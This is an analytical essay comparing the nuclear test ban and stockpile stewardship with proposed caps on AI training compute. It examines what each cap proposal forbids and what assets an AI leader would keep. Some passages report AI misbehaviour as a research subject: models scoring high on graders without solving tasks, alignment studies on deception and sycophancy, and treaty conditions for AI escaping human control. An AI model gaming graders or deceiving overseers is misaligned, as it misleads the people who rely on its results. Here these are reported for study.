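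The reply is more convincing for old warheads than for new ones. A warhead in storage only has to stay close enough to a design that once worked, and inspectors can compare its parts with the originals. A new design would require many more decisions, made by people who had never seen one of their predictions fail. Some of the designers worried about this before the treaty existed. At a 1993 meeting of 22 leading current and retired staff at Los Alamos, one said "the scary part" was that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons.

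Stewardship has probably protected the American arsenal better than the treaty's opponents feared, and the United States has probably kept its lead in proven designs. It is much harder to say how much of its ability to develop new designs has survived.

### The dispute over renewed testing

On 30 October 2025, a few hours before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to test US nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of War doesn't test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people feared a return to explosive tests, while others thought Trump meant tests of missiles and other delivery systems.

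Trump said in a television interview recorded the next day that Russia and China were testing without talking about it, and that the United States would test because others did. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then suggested that the president had meant "non-critical" tests, probably the subcritical experiments that the United States already carries out. The White House had not confirmed this by December. Meanwhile, the United States cast the only vote against an annual United Nations resolution supporting the test ban. The Arms Control Association estimated that preparing an explosion meant only as a demonstration would take at least 18 months, so even an immediate order could hardly have produced one before the spring of 2027. A fully instrumented test could take three years or more and cost several hundred million dollars.

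An instruction to test "on an equal basis" depends on what other countries are doing. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a complete ban. When a reporter asked whether Russia was actually testing, he said only that it had the capability. Russia denied the charge. By 2026 the United States had also made a more specific accusation, that China had carried out an undeclared test near its Lop Nur site in June 2020.

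China and Russia both deny testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs more than 300 monitoring stations, reports that more than eight years have passed since the last declared or detected nuclear explosion. That period includes June 2020, so the organization evidently does not count the alleged Chinese test as detected. A test could still have taken place, because the network may miss extremely small explosions, or larger ones in an underground cavity that muffles the shock, as the Stimson Center, an American research institute that supports the treaty, concedes. *30 years later* (2026), an article by the physicians' group IPPNW for the treaty's anniversary, states that all signatories are complying with it, but the monitoring cannot establish this.

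How much China could have gained from any secret test depends on the size of the explosion. The Academy estimates that a test of less than 10 tons would help an experienced state check only a small fission weapon, which the Arms Control Association says no advanced nuclear power plausibly needs. A test of several hundred tons, which a state might be able to hide, could allow some useful work on the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon. Secret tests of that size would weaken the assumption that China has been unable to add to its test data since 1996.

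The United States and China have discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, such as the American national laboratories. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a CNN report that Chinese officials first raised the idea. *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, adds that the Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites, and that China still refused any talks that might limit the growth of its arsenal. Visits could help settle accusations about very small tests, because the test-ban treaty's short-notice inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

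By mid-November 2026 no state had openly resumed testing. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, was still warning that a new test could set off a "domino effect" (Sputnik, *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应*, 2026). The moratorium has become more important because New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Who would gain from new tests

The Stimson Center argues that further testing would benefit states with small stockpiles and little test data, particularly China and North Korea. Erath makes the common inference that the moratorium favors the United States. Brandon Williams, who now runs the American warhead agency, said at his 2025 Senate confirmation hearing that the United States had collected more test data than anyone else and that he would not advise testing.

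More testing would also shrink the American lead in number of tests, in relative terms. If the United States, China and North Korea each carried out ten more tests, the American total would rise by 1 percent and the Chinese total by 22 percent, while North Korea's total, now six, would more than double. China and North Korea would probably also learn more from each new test than the United States would, since they have more unanswered questions.

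Those who make this case mostly want to keep the ban, and they say less about what the United States would gain from testing. The United States has excellent instruments, and new tests would give a generation of designers their first chance to check their predictions. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about judgment, that chance might be quite valuable to a country with complex weapons. Erath tries to answer two other arguments for American testing. One is that present experiments might be unable to evaluate some new technology, and the other is that the United States should show that it won't be bound by rules its rivals break.

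China does not act as if it wants to test openly. It denies testing and has proposed visits. This fits the modest aims its scientists described in 1993, but it would also fit a government that was content to keep the United States from testing while secretly carrying out very small explosions itself.

### If testing had continued

Whether the ban preserved the American lead depends on what would have happened without it, which cannot be observed. John Holum and the treaty's other American supporters assumed that further testing would let other countries catch up. Past testing rates do not obviously support that assumption. If the United States had conducted about twenty tests a year and China 1.4 for another thirty years, their totals would have reached about 1,630 and 87. China's total would have risen from 4.4 to 5.3 percent of the American total, but the gap between them would have grown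 from 985 tests to more than 1,500.

The rates would surely have changed. The Cold War was over and American testing had become harder to defend at home, while China was growing richer and could have afforded many more tests. If a country learns the most from its first few dozen tests, China might have gained more from its 42 than the United States from its 600. But the United States might have used its tests to develop kinds of warhead it has been unable to certify since 1992, and so moved further ahead.

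The present gap is also hard to measure. A state knows how many tests it has run but not how many of its warheads would fail, and it knows even less about its rivals' warheads. The United States has not exploded a warhead for 34 years, and no one has proved that China has exploded one in the past 30. If either country's designers had made a serious mistake in that time, as American designers did after 1958, their government might not know yet.

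## What would proposed compute caps forbid, and what would they leave in place?

No government has adopted a compute cap, and the proposed caps differ a thousandfold in the largest training run they would allow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found that only four give a figure. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the lowest cap and would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10^25. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, both put the ceiling at 10^27.

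Developers seldom publish how much computation they use, so these ceilings can be compared only roughly with current practice. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the energy that computation consumes, uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as the size of a leading run in 2026. That is a round figure for calculations, and the largest run to date may well exceed it, but it is close enough to show that two of the ceilings are far below what the leading companies now use and the other two are somewhat above it.

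| | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *Keep the Future Human* | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Compared with a run of 3 × 10^26 | 300 times lower | 30 times lower | About 3 times higher | About 3 times higher |
| Existing models | Stay in use | Rules aim at new training | Fall under the ceiling | Fall under the ceiling |
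| Post-training | At most 10^23 FLOP per run on older models | No separate limit | Counts toward the 10^27 | License needed if it makes a model more capable |
| Research | Ban on work toward more capable general AI | No ban; a panel would revise the ceiling | No ban; an agency could lower the ceiling | Frontier work only in one international body |
| Processing speed | No ceiling, but monitoring of clusters above 16 H100 chips | 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, as an example | 10^20 FLOP per second for a running system | 10^19 FLOP per second |

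### The MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, a training run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first submit its code, data and an estimate of the computation, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Larger runs are illegal, although the agreement's technical body may make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same thresholds.

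The draft leaves existing models in use, including those that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 of these. Many have weights that anyone can download, and Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from running them. But the exemption also covers models whose weights only their developer holds, and the articles on training do not require the developer to share them.

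The draft does try to prevent large changes to old models. It classes any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and it bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a company had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train its best model before the agreement took effect. The company could keep the model and run up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on it, about 0.03 percent of the original amount. A competitor without such a model would have to start from scratch with at most 10^24 FLOP, a three-hundredth of what the company had used. The relevant articles limit each run but do not specify whether several runs on the same model count together. If each run counts separately, the owner could exceed 10^23 FLOP of further training through a series of smaller runs.

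The same limits cover distillation only in part. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights. Running an old model to produce examples for a new one does not adjust weights, so the computation behind the old model apparently would not count toward the new model's 10^24 limit. Runs above 10^22 could still use distillation only if it were on an official list of approved methods.

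The draft also does not limit how much people may run the models they already have. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips into a declared facility, but they could still use it for inference. Scher and colleagues explain that controls on inference would have to be more invasive, and would become necessary if someone had already trained a model that was dangerous merely to run. This is one of their reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

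### The ban on research

The MIRI draft is unusual in restricting research as well as computation. An earlier version, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists four kinds of restricted work in its Article VIII:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use
- ways to train models on scattered or consumer hardware
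- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips

Scher and colleagues say they are reluctant to restrict research but consider it necessary. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the smallest clusters that inspectors monitor would have to shrink at the same rate to keep the same control, and consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. An approach other than machine learning might need so few chips that a cap would hardly affect it.

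These restrictions make the MIRI draft different from the nuclear test ban, which left laboratory research legal. The leading AI developers would keep their old models but lose many of the lawful ways to build on them. They could apparently still look for better ways to use those models, because the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting (wording the input to get better results).

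### Ceilings above today's runs

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP on training compute. He aims to block superintelligence while leaving a large AI industry in business. The ceiling needs no exemption for existing models, because it was above the compute used to train any model when he chose it. Below the ceiling, developers of systems that were all three of highly capable, general and autonomous would need a regulator's approval before training them, and would be liable for any harm the systems did, even without fault.

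Aguirre counts computation more strictly than MIRI does. A model's total includes its pretraining, any later fine-tuning and the preparation of its data. If a developer distills a model from a larger one, the larger model's training counts too, so a developer who had spent 9 × 10^26 FLOP on the larger model could spend only 10^26 on the smaller one. Discarded trial models do not count.

The allowance is nevertheless much larger than MIRI's. The owner of a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train could add 7 × 10^26 FLOP of post-training, 7,000 times what the MIRI draft allows in a run. In a footnote, Aguirre suggests that developers might use half of their budget to train a general model and the other half to make it superhuman in a narrower range of tasks.

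*Keep the Future Human* also proposes a limit on how fast anyone may run a model. The ceiling is 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full output of 100,000 H100 chips working as a single system. The test ban has no such limit and leaves states free to use the warheads and computers they have. The proposed ceiling would prevent an owner of very many chips from using them all to run one AI system, but the owner would keep the model.

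According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* sets a speed limit ten times lower and requires a license for training above 10^25 FLOP. It also requires a license for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little computation the modification takes. Aguirre, who endorses the plan, describes it as more centralized than his own because all frontier development would go through a single international institution. That would change what a lead means, since new frontier models would no longer belong to one country.

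Both plans would soon constrain the leading companies if their training runs kept growing at the present rate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* sketches three futures for the size of training runs, and the slowest implies growth by a factor of about 3.5 a year until 2035. At that rate, a developer that trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would reach 10^27 in 2027. A ceiling of 10^27 would therefore let the leader keep scaling up for about a year, while a ceiling of 10^24 would stop it at once.

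The 10^25 figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least definite of the four. They want a "Compute Pause Button", a temporary halt to training above some threshold, but they give 10^25 only as a number that regulatory proposals often cite, and they say that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, one of those colleagues, lists it as a strict limit in a separate paper with Barten, but it is safer to treat it as an illustration.

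### Why the authors chose these numbers

None of the authors can say how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI writes that scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, are of little help. They predict how well a model of a given size will guess the next piece of text, which is hard to translate into what the model can do in the world. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

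Because of this uncertainty, MIRI proposes a low cap. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff an unknown distance away, when the right choice is to brake. It hopes today's best models are below the dangerous level, but it doesn't know how far below, so it would keep new models below today's best. It also expects that an agreement could not take effect for one or two years, and by then better methods would let a 10^24 FLOP training run produce a more capable model. MIRI thinks efficiency is improving even faster than threefold a year.

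MIRI did not set the ceiling even lower because hobbyists should not break the rules by accident and inspectors need to be able to notice a forbidden run. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, so inspectors would be looking for something much smaller than a leading company's data center.

One reader of the post objected that MIRI's proposed ceiling is far below the thresholds in existing law, which are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53. Those thresholds trigger extra duties but do not forbid training, so the gap between the proposal and current law is even wider than the difference in FLOP. Another reader objected that it might be possible to build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. In that case, no enforceable cap would prevent it.

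Miotti's proposed ceiling has risen a thousandfold. In *Taking control* (2023), he and Wasil recommended 10^24 FLOP, partly because the vast majority of AI development needed far less. In *A Narrow Path*, he proposes 10^27, perhaps partly because leading runs grew a great deal in the meantime. The earlier ceiling would now stop every leading developer, while the later one would not yet stop any whose runs are near 3 × 10^26.

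Aguirre expects any fixed cap to go out of date, as do Al Ramiah and colleagues. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and he concedes that if the most capable systems follow the same trend, a cap will not stay useful for long. His plan would let an international agency lower the cap, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts adjust the cap whenever a model matched the previous best with less computation. A cap that fell in step with better methods would hold new models at roughly the same level of capability, which a fixed cap would not.

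### How such an agreement would end

A cap that expired after a few years would preserve a lead only for that long, unless the leader could use the time to gain a more lasting advantage. In the July 2026 paper that assumed a seven-month American lead, Finke asks when states would relax a cap. He surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The United States withdrew in 2002 from a treaty limiting missile defenses. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still do not recognize that withdrawal.

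Members of a compute cap agreement can phase out the cap by raising the limit in steps. Deciding what should trigger each step is harder. A fixed date is simple to check, but companies could spend the years before it preparing to train at full scale as soon as the cap lapsed. A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might not accept its verdict. If the trigger were a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep the cap would be tempted to cause an accident.

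Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a shorter period than in most of the 86 international agreements examined in an earlier study. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data center. The fastest anyone has built a large data center so far is about four months, and he wants members to have time to stay ahead of the outsider. The clause would thus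 protect the members' lead over non-members, but it would not help the United States keep a lead over China if both had joined.

MIRI envisions a much longer halt, potentially lasting decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

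The two plans differ in what a single member can block. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China must approve any lasting change to the thresholds, and each can veto it. Either country, including a leader satisfied with its position, could therefore keep the thresholds where they were. Under Finke's plan, the agreement ends unless the members agree to continue, so a country that felt held back by the cap could decline to renew it. A trailing power worried about a permanent disadvantage would have good reason to prefer Finke's plan, but it would also have to consider who could resume large training runs fastest when the cap ended.

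### Pacing without a ceiling

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for slower progress without proposing a limit on training compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Under his plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, democratic governments would work with the industry to govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

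At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also include a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and other measures to pace the frontier. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

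The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones. A company that had trained a new leading model would have to wait before using it for research on its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and adds that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

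Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström, like MIRI, wants the AI race to stop. He had earlier compared it to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. After reading the second essay, he changed that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

The important difference from a nuclear test ban is that a waiting period makes no training run illegal. A company may train a model of any size as long as it waits, so no existing model becomes illegal for others to reproduce. In Amodei's plan, the export controls would protect the American lead, while the delays would slow the leading companies. If the whole American industry waited six weeks and Chinese developers did not, the delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

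## What would the leading country still have after large training runs stopped?

The assets that the United States would still have under a compute cap include trained models, data, training tasks, records of past experiments, information about how customers use the models, and the know-how of the staff. The records are most like nuclear test data, and the models are least like it. The US government owns its nuclear test data, but these assets belong to several competing American companies, which hide most of them from one another as well as from China.

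### Models

A model's weights are computer files that do not wear out and are easy to copy. Some developers publish them, while others sell access to the model and keep the files private. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, write that an AI company's own staff seem to work with its best model for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it. If a cap took effect during such a period, the leader would start with a better model than any its rivals had seen.

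Stolen weights would help a rival much faster than a stolen bomb design would. Even with Klaus Fuchs's description, Soviet scientists needed years to copy the American bomb, but a state that stole a model's weights would need only chips to run it. A cap would make theft more tempting, because the trailing state could no longer legally train an equal model and inspectors looking for large training runs would probably not notice a copied file.

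Even without theft, others can catch up quickly. In a review of its 2025 findings, the research group Epoch AI wrote that the best models' capabilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year, so a company can hardly keep a market advantage if its models don't improve. But developers could then train models of any size. A low cap would probably slow the imitators, and the leader's existing models would keep their value for longer.

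### Data, training tasks and records

Developers filter the text they train on, buy examples from contractors and have existing models write more. Scale AI, once one of the largest contractors, had revenues above $1.4 billion in 2024, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. A cap on training compute alone would not stop a company from producing more of this material, because writing examples with a model is inference, not training. Nuclear test data cannot grow this way, because a simulation only produces predictions and a new measurement would require another explosion. But model-written examples can repeat the model's mistakes, so they are most useful where a program can check the answers.

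Reinforcement learning depends on such checks. Each task needs a grader, usually automated, that scores the model's attempts. A task might be a program with a bug, along with tests that pass only once the model has fixed it. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build such tasks. These people consistently worried about models that earn a high score without solving the problem, and said it takes many attempts to get a grader right. Tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

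A library of tasks loses value as its owner's models improve. If every attempt at a task succeeds, the results don't show which strategies are better, and developers may drop a task once a model solves it about 70 percent of the time. But a task that is too easy for the leader's model could still help train a weaker one, and a trailing country can buy tasks or write its own. Using the tasks also takes a lot of computing power. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that using one task in one training run costs about $480, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. A tight limit on post-training, like the one in the MIRI draft, could therefore leave much of a large library unused.

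Developers can use records of past experiments to see which ideas work, at what scale, and which promising ones failed. Much of the cost of a model goes into gaining this knowledge. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6 percent going to the final runs behind its released models. The rest went into experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up 22.6 and 12.3 percent of this spending, with wide margins of error.

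Yet the main result of an expensive experiment may fit in a sentence. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could replicate a model for a fraction of the original cost. A weapons laboratory, by contrast, needs detailed measurements to check its codes. The value of the leader's records would also depend on the cap. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, notes on how to keep a run a hundred times larger from failing would have little use, because nobody could legally attempt one. Results from small experiments would stay useful, but a trailing state could repeat those experiments unless the agreement also restricted research, as the MIRI draft does.

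### Users and staff

AI developers would keep collecting data from their users after a cap. Users' requests and corrections show a developer which tasks matter and where its model fails, and Barber and Denain mention that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from user data. Chinese companies have users too, but people probably bring harder work to better models, which would give the leader more informative data.

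Know-how leaks more easily from AI companies than from weapons laboratories. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the American defense think tank CNAS, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two models performed about equally well. Many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, through either distillation or conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Researchers also change employers, although the leading country's companies pay more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts typical pay for junior researchers at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that copying saves them only part of the work.

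MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that weapons designers' judgment fades without practice, and the same applies to some AI staff. Under a low cap, people could still practice on small training runs, but those who know how to manage the largest runs could not practice that skill. Handing work to AI models may have a similar effect. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months, and another said that on days when everything broke, they realized they had no idea what they had been doing.

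The table compares each of these assets with nuclear test data.

| Asset | Information or working product? | Does it lose value? | Can a rival copy or steal it? | Can a rival rebuild it under a cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test data | Information | Slowly, but it helps less with new designs | Yes, but the rival must still build the weapon | Hardly, except with an ally's help |
| Models | Working product | Yes, once others match them | Yes, and stolen weights work at once on enough chips | Only with better methods, if the original run is now illegal |
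| Curated and synthetic data | Information | Slowly | Yes | Mostly, though a weaker model writes worse examples |
| Training tasks and graders | Working tools | Yes, as models master them | Yes, and vendors sell similar ones | Yes, for a price |
| Records of experiments | Information | Yes, as methods change | Yes, sometimes by word of mouth | Small experiments only |
| Usage data | Information | Yes, as customers' needs change | Yes | Yes, with enough users |
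| Staff know-how | Skill | Yes, without practice | By hiring the people | Partly, on permitted runs |

### A stock that can do research

The Livermore weapons laboratory's main product was nuclear tests, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, because the weapons were made elsewhere once tests had settled a design. A test ban stopped the laboratory from making that product. An AI company's main product is the model, and under the MIRI draft it could keep selling the models it had. Those models can also do some of the work of the researchers who built them, while a record of nuclear tests can only inform researchers' work.

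Anthropic, a leading AI company, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase by May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

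Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Judgment about what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour and asked models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

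*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could develop training methods by themselves. It covered ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of sticking to the truth). For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing methods, and testing each method on a small open model, which took about half an hour on one chip. The agents' best methods reduced all ten behaviors and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

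The agents also did better than 28 experienced human researchers, who had proposed methods for seven of the failures. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the humans. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

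A further experiment suggests that automated researchers do better when they can read experimental records. When Chen and colleagues kept the agents from reading one another's results, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap on sycophancy, down from 23.3 percent. The team ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence. If the result holds up, a company with years of experimental records could get more use from them by giving its models access.

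### Small experiments and large models

All of the proposed caps would allow the computation in these experiments. Half an hour on one chip uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the 10^22 at which the MIRI draft starts requiring approval. The draft's ban on capability research might also not cover work like Chen and colleagues', which aimed to make models safer.

It would be much harder on the kind of work studied in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave 20 models eight problems in AI research, including the choice of pretraining data. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip, or about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The tested model planned and interpreted experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert on each problem with 2.3 times less computation (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But none of the 540 model submissions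 that were classified contained a truly new component. When the scoring method was hidden on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models tried fell by about half.

These results also don't show that AI models can replace large experiments. In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. At a cost of about $18,000, the agents recovered 97 percent of the possible improvement, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models. Real work is also less tidy than a benchmark. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

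Researchers disagree about how much the size of experiments matters. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether research labor can replace computing power. Their main model suggested that it can, but they warned that this might not hold if progress requires experiments as large as the leading training runs. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that giving OpenAI's Codex agent much more powerful chips did not improve its papers, and attributes this to poor experimental design. This suggests that weaker research agents would gain little from more chips, but better agents might be limited by small experiments.

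*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the earlier findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that pretraining methods have improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models. If that is right, two years of progress would bring a 2.25-fold improvement at small scale and a 6.25-fold improvement at large scale, and a low cap on training compute would slow research by AI models as well as by people.

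Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI research could keep accelerating with no increase in human labor or training compute, which is close to the situation of a leader already at the ceiling. Their condition multiplies three responses:

- how much training efficiency grows with research effort (about 1)
- how much research effort grows when models improve (the main unknown)
- how much models improve when training becomes more efficient (about 6.5, on a scale based on Epoch AI's index of capabilities)

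Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at roughly 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though they think it is rising. At 9 percent, the leader's models would still contribute to research, but progress would gradually slow.

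The leader's advantage over a rival would depend on how much better its research models are. On Jaffe and Sherburn's problems, the best models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. A country seven months behind on that trend would need about five times as much computation for the same result (2^(7/3) ≈ 5). But the quality of the final result when the whole budget is spent has doubled only every 14.6 months, so the same lag would lower quality by a factor of about 1.4. A country short of chips would be at a much greater disadvantage.

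A somewhat weaker model can also help improve a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Anthropic had already trained the strong model that Sonnet 5 was improving, and a trailing country might have no comparable model to start from.

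## How far can existing models be improved without a new large training run?

Developers can greatly improve an existing model's performance without pretraining a new one. They can train it further (usually with reinforcement learning), let it use more computation on each problem, or give it better software. All three methods have produced large gains, but a cap would affect them very differently. The MIRI draft, for example, would limit further training of an old model to 10^23 FLOP per run while leaving inference unlimited.

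### Reinforcement learning

Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at its tasks rather than adjusting its weights. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured this for Olmo 3, an open model whose larger version has 32 billion weights. In the last stages of training its reasoning version, generating attempts took 87 percent of the energy. The chips that adjust the weights sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for more attempts.

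These stages took about 97,000 chip-hours, or 9 percent of the 1.12 million used to train the underlying model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower share for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model whose reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining. The compute used for this kind of training has grown quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1.

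Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how a model's success rate rises with this kind of training. They found an S-shaped curve:

gain = (ceiling − starting rate) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation spent so far, C_mid is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a tenth of C_mid brings 9 percent of the possible gain and ten times C_mid brings 91 percent, so further computation adds little. The curve was regular enough to predict the second half of a 100,000-hour run from the first half.

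The ceiling depends on the method. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 52 to 61 percent. A developer whose model has stopped improving can therefore sometimes raise the ceiling through research, but the MIRI draft would ban this kind of research.

### Gains from an unchanged starting model

The coding company Cursor has twice built a product on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes some further pretraining on code, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a second, larger effort. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

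| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3 (from Cursor engineers' own work) | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench 3.1 (harder) | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing software bugs) | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

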